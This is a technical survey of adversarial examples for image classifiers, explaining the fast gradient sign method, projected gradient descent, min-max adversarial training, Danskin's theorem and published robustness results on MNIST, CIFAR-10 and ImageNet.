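# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent and its effect on learned representations

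## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and representations

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to raise a machine-learning model's loss, usually until the model gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly puts the altered copy in an unrelated class. Adversarial training is a defence in which the network learns from adversarial examples that are recomputed as its weights change. The examples often come from projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes small steps that raise the loss while staying within the limit. Researchers study adversarial training as a security measure and because it appears to alter which features of an image a network relies on.

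### Classifiers, losses and representations

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of numbers x, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score as the label. The scores depend on the model's parameters θ, which training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability of y. The loss is about 0.01 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, and about 4.6 if it gives it 1%.

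Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and moves θ a little in the opposite direction. An attacker holds θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to x instead. This gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry for each number in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02.

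A deep network computes its scores in layers. The last hidden layer produces a vector of activations φ(x), which is the representation of the image x. The final layer is a linear classifier that computes the score for class k as a weighted sum wₖ·φ(x) plus a constant. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet model, the representation has 4,096 entries, and the final layer uses them to compute 1,000 scores. Two images with nearly the same representation therefore get nearly the same scores, and a small change to the pixels can alter the label only by changing the representation.

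### Measuring the size of a change

If an image of three grey pixels changes from (100, 150, 200) to (108, 142, 208), the perturbation is (8, −8, 8). Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute entry, 8. Its L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(64 + 64 + 64), or about 13.9. The L-infinity ball of radius ε = 8 around the original contains every image whose first pixel is between 92 and 108, second between 142 and 158, and third between 192 and 208. This ball is a cube, and the changed image is at one of its corners. The L2 ball of radius 8 is a round ball inside that cube. It allows a change of 8 to one pixel if the other two stay the same, or a change of about 4.6 to all three.

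The L2 and L-infinity norms can differ greatly in images with many pixels. In a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, changing every number by 8 gives an L2 norm of about 443. An L2 limit of 443 would also let an attacker turn a single black pixel white. An L-infinity limit of 8 rules that out, which is one reason to use it as a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person".

Image files usually store pixel values from 0 to 255, and many programs divide them by 255 before the network receives them. A strength ε of 8 on the 0–255 scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the resulting 0–1 scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) states every ε on the 0–255 scale, and whole-number values below, such as "ε = 8", are also on that scale.

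Most of the experiments use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, and each photograph is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and researchers commonly test on its 50,000-image validation set.

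### The discovery of adversarial examples

Attacks on classifiers predate the current interest in deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

Two papers from 2013 introduced the use of gradients to construct adversarial examples. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradient descent to lower a classifier's score for the true class while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. On MNIST, they turned a "3" into an image that a linear classifier labelled "7", although it only weakly resembled a 7. They also attacked malicious-PDF detectors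 that use keyword counts. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

The PDF experiment tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and submits them to the target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and evaded detection almost as often as with full knowledge. The neural networks they tested at first seemed much harder to evade because the gradient was close to zero over large regions, which stopped the descent early. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, the attack succeeded more often, so an attack may fail because its search is weak.

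Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they used L-BFGS, an approximate optimiser, to search for the perturbation of smallest L2 norm that produced that label. They found one for every sample they tried. On MNIST, a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a 0–1 scale, reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still labelled 51% of them correctly.

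The examples also transferred between networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set. Examples built for one network caused an error rate of 5.9% in a network of the same design trained on the other half. Enlarging the perturbation to 0.1 per pixel raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for Gaussian noise of the same size.

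"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a test on a large network that had learned from YouTube images without labels. A car detector was trained on the network's last layer, with the network itself left unchanged. Small perturbations to the images made the detector miss cars it had previously recognised. Because the detector's only input was the last layer's output, the perturbations must have caused these errors by changing the representation.

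### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in regions of the input space that random sampling would very rarely hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which starts from a linear score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Add a perturbation δ whose entries are all at most ε in size. The score changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|, and it does so when δᵢ equals ε with the sign of wᵢ. The largest possible change is therefore

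ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is m, this equals εmn. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are, while its effect on the score grows in proportion to their number.

Suppose n = 10,000, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. The worst perturbation contributes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 at each pixel, always in the same direction, and shifts the score by 10. If a coin toss sets the sign of each change instead, each pixel still contributes 0.001 in size, but about half the contributions are negative. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. The two perturbations have the same L-infinity and L2 norms and differ only in their signs, but the worst perturbation typically moves the score a hundred times further than the random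 one.

For other weights, a perturbation of size ε changes the linear model's output by ε‖w‖₁ in the worst case and typically by about ε‖w‖₂ if its signs are random. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, proved a matching result for noise drawn uniformly from the L-infinity ball. To cause errors at a given small rate, this noise must be ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, up to constants. For weights pointing in a random direction in d dimensions, the ratio is about 0.8√d. If only one pixel has nonzero weight, the ratio is 1, and random noise about as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation is enough to cause errors at that rate.

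*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) showed that in the L2 norm the factor of about √d also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary, the surface where the label switches, is nearly flat close to the image. Its estimates agreed well with measurements on deep networks. It also showed that when an attacker can search only within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the smallest change that fools a linear classifier is only about ten times as large as it would be without that restriction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a linear example with 2,500 dimensions in which robustness to random noise is at least 15 times the adversarial robustness.

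Training on random noise is a poor defence against adversarial examples. On MNIST at ε = 0.25 (0–1 scale), Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate on adversarial examples of 89.4% for a standard network, 86.2% for a network trained with ±ε added at random to each pixel, and 17.9% for an adversarially trained network.

### The fast gradient sign method

The linear argument also yields an attack. Near the image x, the loss after a small perturbation δ is approximately

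L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

The second term is a linear score with the gradient in place of the weights, so its maximum over the L-infinity ball follows as before:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and takes one step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised its error from 1.6% to 99%.

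For deep networks the step is only an approximation, though often a damaging one. Kurakin and colleagues report error rates between about 63% and 69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32. The error rate changes little over this sixteenfold range, which suggests that the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the loss behaves further away. This is a reason to recompute the gradient at each step, as PGD does.

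How far linearity explains adversarial examples is still disputed. In its favour, Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified the same adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This would happen if the models learned similar weights from similar data, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that one can construct classes of images on which linear models are not vulnerable. They attributed adversarial examples to a decision boundary that lies close to the data because it is tilted towards them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the premise that networks are linear around an image. Many networks are piecewise linear, and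 the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This rules out exact linearity around the image, but it does not show that the slopes of neighbouring pieces differ much, and FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient to stay roughly right. The calculation for a linear score is still sound, but it is uncertain how much of a deep network's behaviour it covers.

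### Three claims about adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) claim in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a sufficiently large network trained on PGD examples resists a wide range of attacks, including attacks not used in training. Resistance is measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly under a specified attack at a specified strength. Clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the inputs are unmodified.

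Kurakin and colleagues observed that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. They recommended drawing ε at random for each training example, and used a normal distribution truncated to between 0 and 16. They trained with one-step attacks, so applying their recommendation to PGD training requires separate evidence.

Adversarial training is also claimed to make representations rely on discriminative features that survive small perturbations (robust features) and react less to noise. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) treats the training as a way to limit the distortion of internal representations. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compared pictures of learned features and found patterns that agree with human perception after adversarial training, while those of a standard network looked like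 noise. This comparison was made by eye and concerns how the features look, not how they respond to noise.

Even a linear model can become more robust to an attack without becoming more robust to random noise. If the 10,000 weights of ±0.01 are replaced with 100 weights of ±0.1 and the rest are set to zero, the worst perturbation at ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 1 instead of 10. A perturbation of the same size with random signs still shifts the score by about 0.1.

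## How projected gradient descent is computed and used in training

FGSM computes one gradient, at the original image, and relies on it for the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and computes a new gradient before each one. If x is the original image and x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the altered image after t steps, the next image is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))].

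Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any image that has left the L-infinity ball around x to the nearest point of the ball. Each step moves uphill on the loss. The method is called "descent" because optimisation usually aims to minimise a function, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as PGD on the negative of the loss.

### The parts of the update

PGD uses the sign of the gradient for the same reason as FGSM, because no other step of at most α per pixel raises the linear approximation of the loss more. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, add the practical reason that gradients at unmodified images are typically too small for efficient progress. If a pixel's gradient entry is 0.0003, a plain gradient step with α = 2 moves the pixel by 0.0006, while the sign step moves it by 2. Taking the sign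 also makes α easier to choose, because α is then the distance each pixel moves. However, a pixel with almost no influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one.

Projection onto an L-infinity ball clips each pixel separately, moving any value outside its allowed range to the nearer end and leaving the rest unchanged. This gives the nearest point in the ball because the squared distance is a sum of one term per pixel. The ball limits each pixel separately, so each term can be minimised on its own. An L2 ball limits all the pixels jointly, so projecting onto it shrinks the whole perturbation. If the perturbation has length 10 and the radius is 8, projection multiplies every entry by 0.8.

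A second clip keeps the result a valid image. The formula in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) combines the two limits, so each pixel stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 3 can take values from 0 to 11.

Kurakin and colleagues had already described nearly the same attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). Their basic iterative method starts at the unmodified image, moves each pixel by 1 per step and clips after every step. They chose the number of steps by rule of thumb, so that the image could reach the edge of the ball without too much computation. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, describe PGD as this method with a random start, in which each pixel begins at an offset drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. They trace the idea to Tramèr and colleagues,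 who added noise before an FGSM step to attack models with gradient masking. In such models, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to finding adversarial examples, even though they exist nearby. A random start also lets repeated runs explore different parts of the ball. Usage varies, however, and Maini and colleagues also use the name PGD for the version that starts at the clean image.

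The step size and the number of steps together limit how far the attack can move a pixel. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8, so a pixel can move by at most 14. Starting from the centre of its allowed range, it can reach either end in four steps, but seven steps are not enough to cross the full range of 16. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, on the 0–1 scale.

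### A worked example

The example is again the image of three grey pixels (100, 150, 200), with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps. If the random start gives the offsets (+5, −3, 0) and the signs of the gradient are (+, +, −) at every step, each step adds (+2, +2, −2) to the offsets and clips each offset to between −8 and +8.

| Step | Offsets before clipping | Offsets after clipping | Pixels that clipping changes |
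|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (+5, −3, 0) | |
| 1 | (+7, −1, −2) | (+7, −1, −2) | none |
| 2 | (+9, +1, −4) | (+8, +1, −4) | first |
| 3 | (+10, +3, −6) | (+8, +3, −6) | first |
| 4 | (+10, +5, −8) | (+8, +5, −8) | first |
| 5 | (+10, +7, −10) | (+8, +7, −8) | first and third |
| 6 | (+10, +9, −10) | (+8, +8, −8) | all three |
| 7 | (+10, +10, −10) | (+8, +8, −8) | all three |

The attack ends at the image (108, 158, 192), a corner of the ball. The third pixel reaches an offset of exactly −8 at step 4, so clipping does not affect it until step 5. The second clip changes nothing because all the values are far from 0 and 255. If the third pixel had started at 5 instead of 200, it would have stopped at an offset of −5, where its value is 0.

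Taking seven steps instead of one helps only if the gradient's signs change along the way. If the signs stay constant, FGSM would go from the clean image to (+8, +8, −8) in a single step, and the basic iterative method with α = 2 would get there in four.

Suppose the gradient's sign at the first pixel turns negative after step 3. The pixel's offsets are then +5, +7, +8, +8, +6, +4, +2 and 0, so it ends at its original value. If the attack clipped only at the end instead of after every step, the offset would rise to +11 before falling and would finish at +3.

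The gradient's signs may also flip back and forth. If the loss is highest when a pixel's offset is +4 and the step is fixed at 2, a pixel at +5 moves to +3, then back to +5, and never settles. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) observed frequent, similar cycles at the edge of the ball in attacks that failed to change the label, but none in the interior. At the edge, the loss keeps rising towards a point outside the ball, clipping keeps pushing the image back, and the remaining pixels alternate between the same few positions.

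### The min-max objective and the training loop

Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training replaces each image's loss with the highest loss in the ball around it. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the set of allowed perturbations and E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. They trace objectives of this kind to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.

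If the inner maximum for an image is close to zero, no attack using perturbations in S can make the model err on that image. The loss at the perturbation PGD finds can be lower than this maximum but never higher, so a low loss on PGD examples is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

The training loop alternates between the two problems. It processes the training set in minibatches, small groups of images that share one weight update.

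```
for each minibatch B:
    for each image x with label y in B:
        δ ← random offsets, each uniform in [−ε, ε]
        repeat K times:
            g ← ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)
            δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
            δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 255) − x
    θ ← θ − η · (average over B of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y))
```

The learning rate η sets the size of the weight update. The network trains on the attacked images x + δ with their original labels. The loop discards each δ after the update and uses the updated weights to compute a new one the next time the image comes up. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once each time an image came up, since each later run starts from a new random point.

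### Danskin's theorem

The last line of the loop treats δ as a constant, although changing θ also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this still produces the correct gradient of the worst-case loss.

For a single image, write g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y) and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over S. The theorem assumes that S is compact (closed and bounded, as the ball is), that g is differentiable in θ for every δ, and that this gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. The slope of φ in a direction h is then the largest value of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ*) over all perturbations δ* that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation attains it,

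∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

To get the gradient of the worst-case loss, a trainer can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and compute the ordinary gradient of the loss.

For the loss g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with δ between −1 and 1, the worst δ equals θ when θ is also in that range, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 0.6, the worst δ is 0.6 and the slope of φ is 0.6. If δ stays at 0.6, g becomes 0.6θ − 0.18, which has the same slope. Raising θ to 0.61 moves the worst δ to 0.61, but this change in δ adds only 0.00005 to the loss because g is flat in δ at its peak.

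Real networks violate these conditions in several ways. Most contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and many contain max-pooling units, which output the largest of several activations. Both create kinks in the loss, which are points where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have zero total volume, so training will practically never land on one.

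PGD also finds local maxima, while the theorem concerns global ones. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller region S′ around it, and that the theorem applies to S′. This shows that a small weight update lowers the loss against an attacker confined to S′, but the worst loss in the full ball could still rise. Maini and colleagues say that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, and justify adversarial training by its good results in practice.

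A difficulty remains when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary from the theorem, which says that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers φ, provided the gradient is not zero. Their proof shows that φ rises along the gradient. If φ is smooth, it must then fall in the opposite direction, but φ can have a kink where perturbations tie. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher gives the counterexample g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, for which the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A step against that gradient makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss.

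In the previous example, θ = 0 was already the best value, but the same failure can occur where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie at θ = (0, 0), and that near this point their losses are a constant plus θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂. The worst-case loss is then the constant plus θ₁ + 2|θ₂|, and lowering θ₁ alone reduces it. PGD returns only one of the perturbations. If it returns the first, the gradient is (1, 2), and a step of −t(1, 2) lowers the first perturbation's loss by 5t but raises the second's by 3t. The worst-case loss therefore rises by 3t, however small t is.

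In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published the general result that a step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example may increase the robust loss, whatever the learning rate. Their remedy is to find several adversarial examples for each image and combine the gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this as a weighted combination, with the weights chosen by optimisation. In the example above, equal weights on (1, 2) and (1, −2) give (1, 0), and a step against that gradient lowers both losses.

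How much this matters in practice is less clear. Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same trouble whenever the weight update is large enough to make the perturbation with the second-highest loss the one with the highest. Cevher shows that perturbations optimised from different starting points remain well apart while reaching similar losses, so near-ties appear to be common. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues' combined gradients made robustness rise faster early in training, and more stably. However, PGD training did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of the minibatch. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this result.

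The two-perturbation example suggests one possible reason. After the harmful step, the second perturbation is the worst, with gradient (1, −2). If PGD finds it, the next step brings θ to (−2t, 0), where the worst-case loss is 2t below its starting value. A sequence of updates can therefore lower the worst-case loss even when some of them raise it. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss fall steadily during training, as one would expect if this happens often, but they measured it only on the examples that PGD found.

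### How good the attack is at finding the maximum

The argument for PGD training therefore depends on how close PGD comes to the true inner maximum. A deep network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the image, and an uphill search could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images from the MNIST evaluation set and five from the CIFAR-10 evaluation set. For both a standard network and an adversarially trained one, they started PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ball around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

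The runs ended at many different points, and the distances between pairs of them were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8, that expected distance is about 362 in the L2 norm, compared with 887 between opposite corners of the ball. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point, so the end points were separate peaks. Some of them lay in directions in which the loss initially decreases from the clean image.

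For each image and network, the final losses at the peaks were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They were much lower for the adversarially trained network. In separate plots of 20 runs per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

This is good evidence that the starting point matters little, which supports running PGD once per visit during training. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly better maxima. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks.

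The experiment cannot establish that much, because it covered only ten images and random starts are likely to find a peak only if uphill paths lead to it from a reasonable share of the ball. If the paths to a much higher peak started in one millionth of the ball's volume, 100,000 starts would have less than a 10% chance of landing in that region. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist, and claim only that they are hard to find with gradients. All the runs also used the same update rule, so their agreement shows that PGD gives consistent results, but a different rule might reach other peaks.

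They also all maximised cross-entropy, although an attacker wants to cause errors and a higher loss does not always mean an error. Suppose there are three classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 40% and the two others with 30% each, for a loss of 0.92. Another gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 50%, for a loss of 0.80. Only the second causes an error, even though its loss is lower. Cevher objects to the usual objective on similar grounds. Minimising cross-entropy is reasonable for the trainer because, up to a constant factor, it is an upper bound on the error rate, but maximising an upper bound may not cause any errors. He proposes that the attacker instead maximise the amount by which a wrong class outscores the correct one.

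Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, measured how much the choice of loss matters. They attacked adversarially trained networks at ε = 8 with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs. With cross-entropy loss, the attack reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 70.28%. A targeted version, which tries several wrong classes in turn and uses a loss based on differences between class scores, reduced it to 67.29%. On a CIFAR-100 network (100 classes instead of ten), the figures were 44.06% and 38.81%.

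The targeted attack took about seven times as long on the CIFAR-10 network, so extra computation could have explained the gap. But Al-Najjar and Jelasity also built an attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to score differences. It reached 67.44% on the same network in 275 seconds, against 272 seconds for cross-entropy alone, so it found errors that maximising cross-entropy had missed in almost no extra time. The tight clusters of Mądry and colleagues could not have revealed these errors.

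Adjusting the step size seems to matter less. Doldo and colleagues compared Auto-PGD with ordinary fixed-step PGD on seven networks, using cross-entropy for both, and ordinary PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on five. They also report only marginal differences from changing Auto-PGD's loss, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of five points on CIFAR-100.

### What training costs

Each PGD step runs the image forward through the whole network and then computes a gradient backward through it, which takes about as much computation as a weight update. Training with K steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as standard training, or eight times as much with seven attack steps and one update. Shafahi and colleagues measured a slightly lower ratio on CIFAR-10, where standard training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418 minutes, about 6.9 times as long.

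The computation required is a serious obstacle on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues cite a team that trained with 30-step attacks on 128 GPUs, using 31 times as much computation as standard training.

"Free" adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights θ and the perturbation δ. A weight update already requires a backward pass, and continuing it to the input gives the gradient for δ with almost no extra computation. Because this provides only one attack step per weight update, the method trains on each minibatch m times in a row. It also divides the number of passes through the training set by m, so the total number of weight updates stays the same as in standard training.

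The resulting attack differs from PGD in some details. The weights change between attack steps, so each step uses a gradient that is one update out of date. The step size is the full ε. The perturbation starts at zero and carries over from one minibatch to the next, so new images begin with a perturbation computed for other images. With these settings, each entry of δ is always −ε, 0 or +ε.

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 repeats took 785 minutes and reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.82% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at ε = 8. The network trained with seven-step PGD had 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% robust accuracy. The number of repeats is a compromise, since m = 2 gave only 33.92% robust accuracy, while m = 10 lowered clean accuracy to 83.94% without improving robustness.

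Free training was also faster on ImageNet, but it was less accurate than PGD training. At ε = 4, free training with m = 4 took 3,016 minutes and reached a robust accuracy of 31.8% against 100-step PGD. Training with two PGD steps took 10,435 minutes but reached 36.3%, and its clean accuracy was about four points higher. The method is "free" only relative to a long standard training schedule. *Fast is better than free* (2020) objects that it still needs over ten hours to train a robust CIFAR-10 network, when standard training can take minutes.

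Doldo and colleagues reduced the computation PGD requires by stopping it early. With a fixed step size and a fixed network, each image depends only on the previous one. If the attack returns to an earlier image, it will therefore repeat the same steps forever, and if none of them has caused an error yet, none will. Their version stores a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stops as soon as a fingerprint recurs or the predicted label changes.

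They tested it on 12 robust networks with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. The robust accuracies matched those from the full runs exactly. The number of steps fell by up to 96%, and by about 90% or more on four of the five ImageNet networks. On two CIFAR-100 networks it fell by less than 2%, because most of the images that resisted the attack produced no cycle within the limit.

These savings apply to evaluation, where attacks run for many steps. Doldo and colleagues suggest that stopping early could speed up adversarial training too, but they did not test this. Detecting cycles would probably save little in a seven-step attack, since even on the network with the quickest cycles, half of the resistant images needed 33 steps or more before the attack stopped. Stopping at the first error would save steps, as a successful attack typically needed only two or three, but the network would then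 learn from images that only just cross the decision boundary instead of the highest-loss images that PGD can find in the ball.

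## Evidence from attacking the trained models

A low loss on PGD examples during training shows only that a network resists one attack on its training images. Mądry and colleagues therefore attacked their trained networks on test images, using both PGD and other attacks. Newer networks and stronger attacks have since superseded their 2017 results, but many later evaluations follow the same design.

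### The 2017 tests

Some attacks were white-box, and others used perturbations computed on another network, such as an independently trained copy or a copy with standard training. Besides FGSM and PGD, the tests included PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the wrong classes instead of using cross-entropy.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small convolutional network, a type that slides the same small filters across the whole image. With standard training it labelled 99.2% of the clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale). For CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet, a deep network in which each block adds its output to its input, and made its layers ten times wider. With standard training it reached a clean accuracy of 95.2%. PGD training at ε = 0.3 and ε = 8 gave these accuracies:

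| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with more steps (100 and 20) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss (40 and 30 steps) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD transferred from an independently trained copy (40 and 7 steps) | 96.0% | 64.2% |

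An attack with restarts succeeds on an image if any of its runs succeeds. On MNIST, increasing the number of 40-step runs from one to 20 raised the error rate from 6.8% to 9.6%. This qualifies the finding that PGD reaches similar losses from every starting point, since a small difference in loss can decide whether the model misclassifies a borderline image.

Perturbations computed on a standard network had almost no effect on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which kept an accuracy of 86.0%. An attacker with access only to the standard network would therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable the adversarially trained one is.

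Both networks did as well or better when the attack was weaker than in training, but the MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply just beyond ε = 0.3. Mądry and colleagues also reported good accuracy on MNIST under L2 attacks, even at a radius of 4.5, but *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) later found the same network highly susceptible to L2 perturbations.

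### Small networks and constant predictions

Mądry and colleagues repeated the MNIST training on networks of different sizes. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. Each larger network had twice as many filters and hidden units as the one before. A small network could classify images accurately after standard training, but after PGD training it predicted the same class for every image.

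The min-max objective explains why training would settle there. A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% on every image has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. If a network assigns the correct class a probability of 99% on clean images, but an attack can reduce that probability to 1%, its worst-case loss is 4.6. A network too small to be both accurate and robust can therefore lower its worst-case loss by making the same prediction for every image.

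Larger networks had lower loss on PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the L-infinity balls around the points, drawn as squares. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend more, and a network needs more capacity to produce it. Larger networks with standard training also resisted one-step attacks somewhat better, especially at small ε.

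### Label leaking

A year earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using one-step attacks. After they trained a network on FGSM examples, the FGSM attack made images easier for it to classify. The network labelled 88.7% of attacked images correctly, against 76.6% of clean ones.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label and then applies one simple, predictable change, so the perturbation carries information about the label. A network trained on many such images can learn to recognise this pattern. They count a label as leaked if the network is right on an adversarial example built with the true label but wrong on one built without it. By this measure, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale). The leaks had gone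 unnoticed because the network made far more errors on adversarial examples.

The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore trained their main network on one-step adversarial examples aimed at the class it assigned the lowest probability. Under the same attack at ε = 8, accuracy was 74.5% with this training and 27.2% with standard training. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points, to 77.6%.

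This robustness did not extend to attacks with several steps. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated the least-likely-class step ten times with a step size of 1, accuracy at ε = 8 fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of a standard network. Under the basic iterative method, which moves away from the true label, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the standard one, at 23.5% against 26.4%. They also trained on iterated examples but gained no robustness, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

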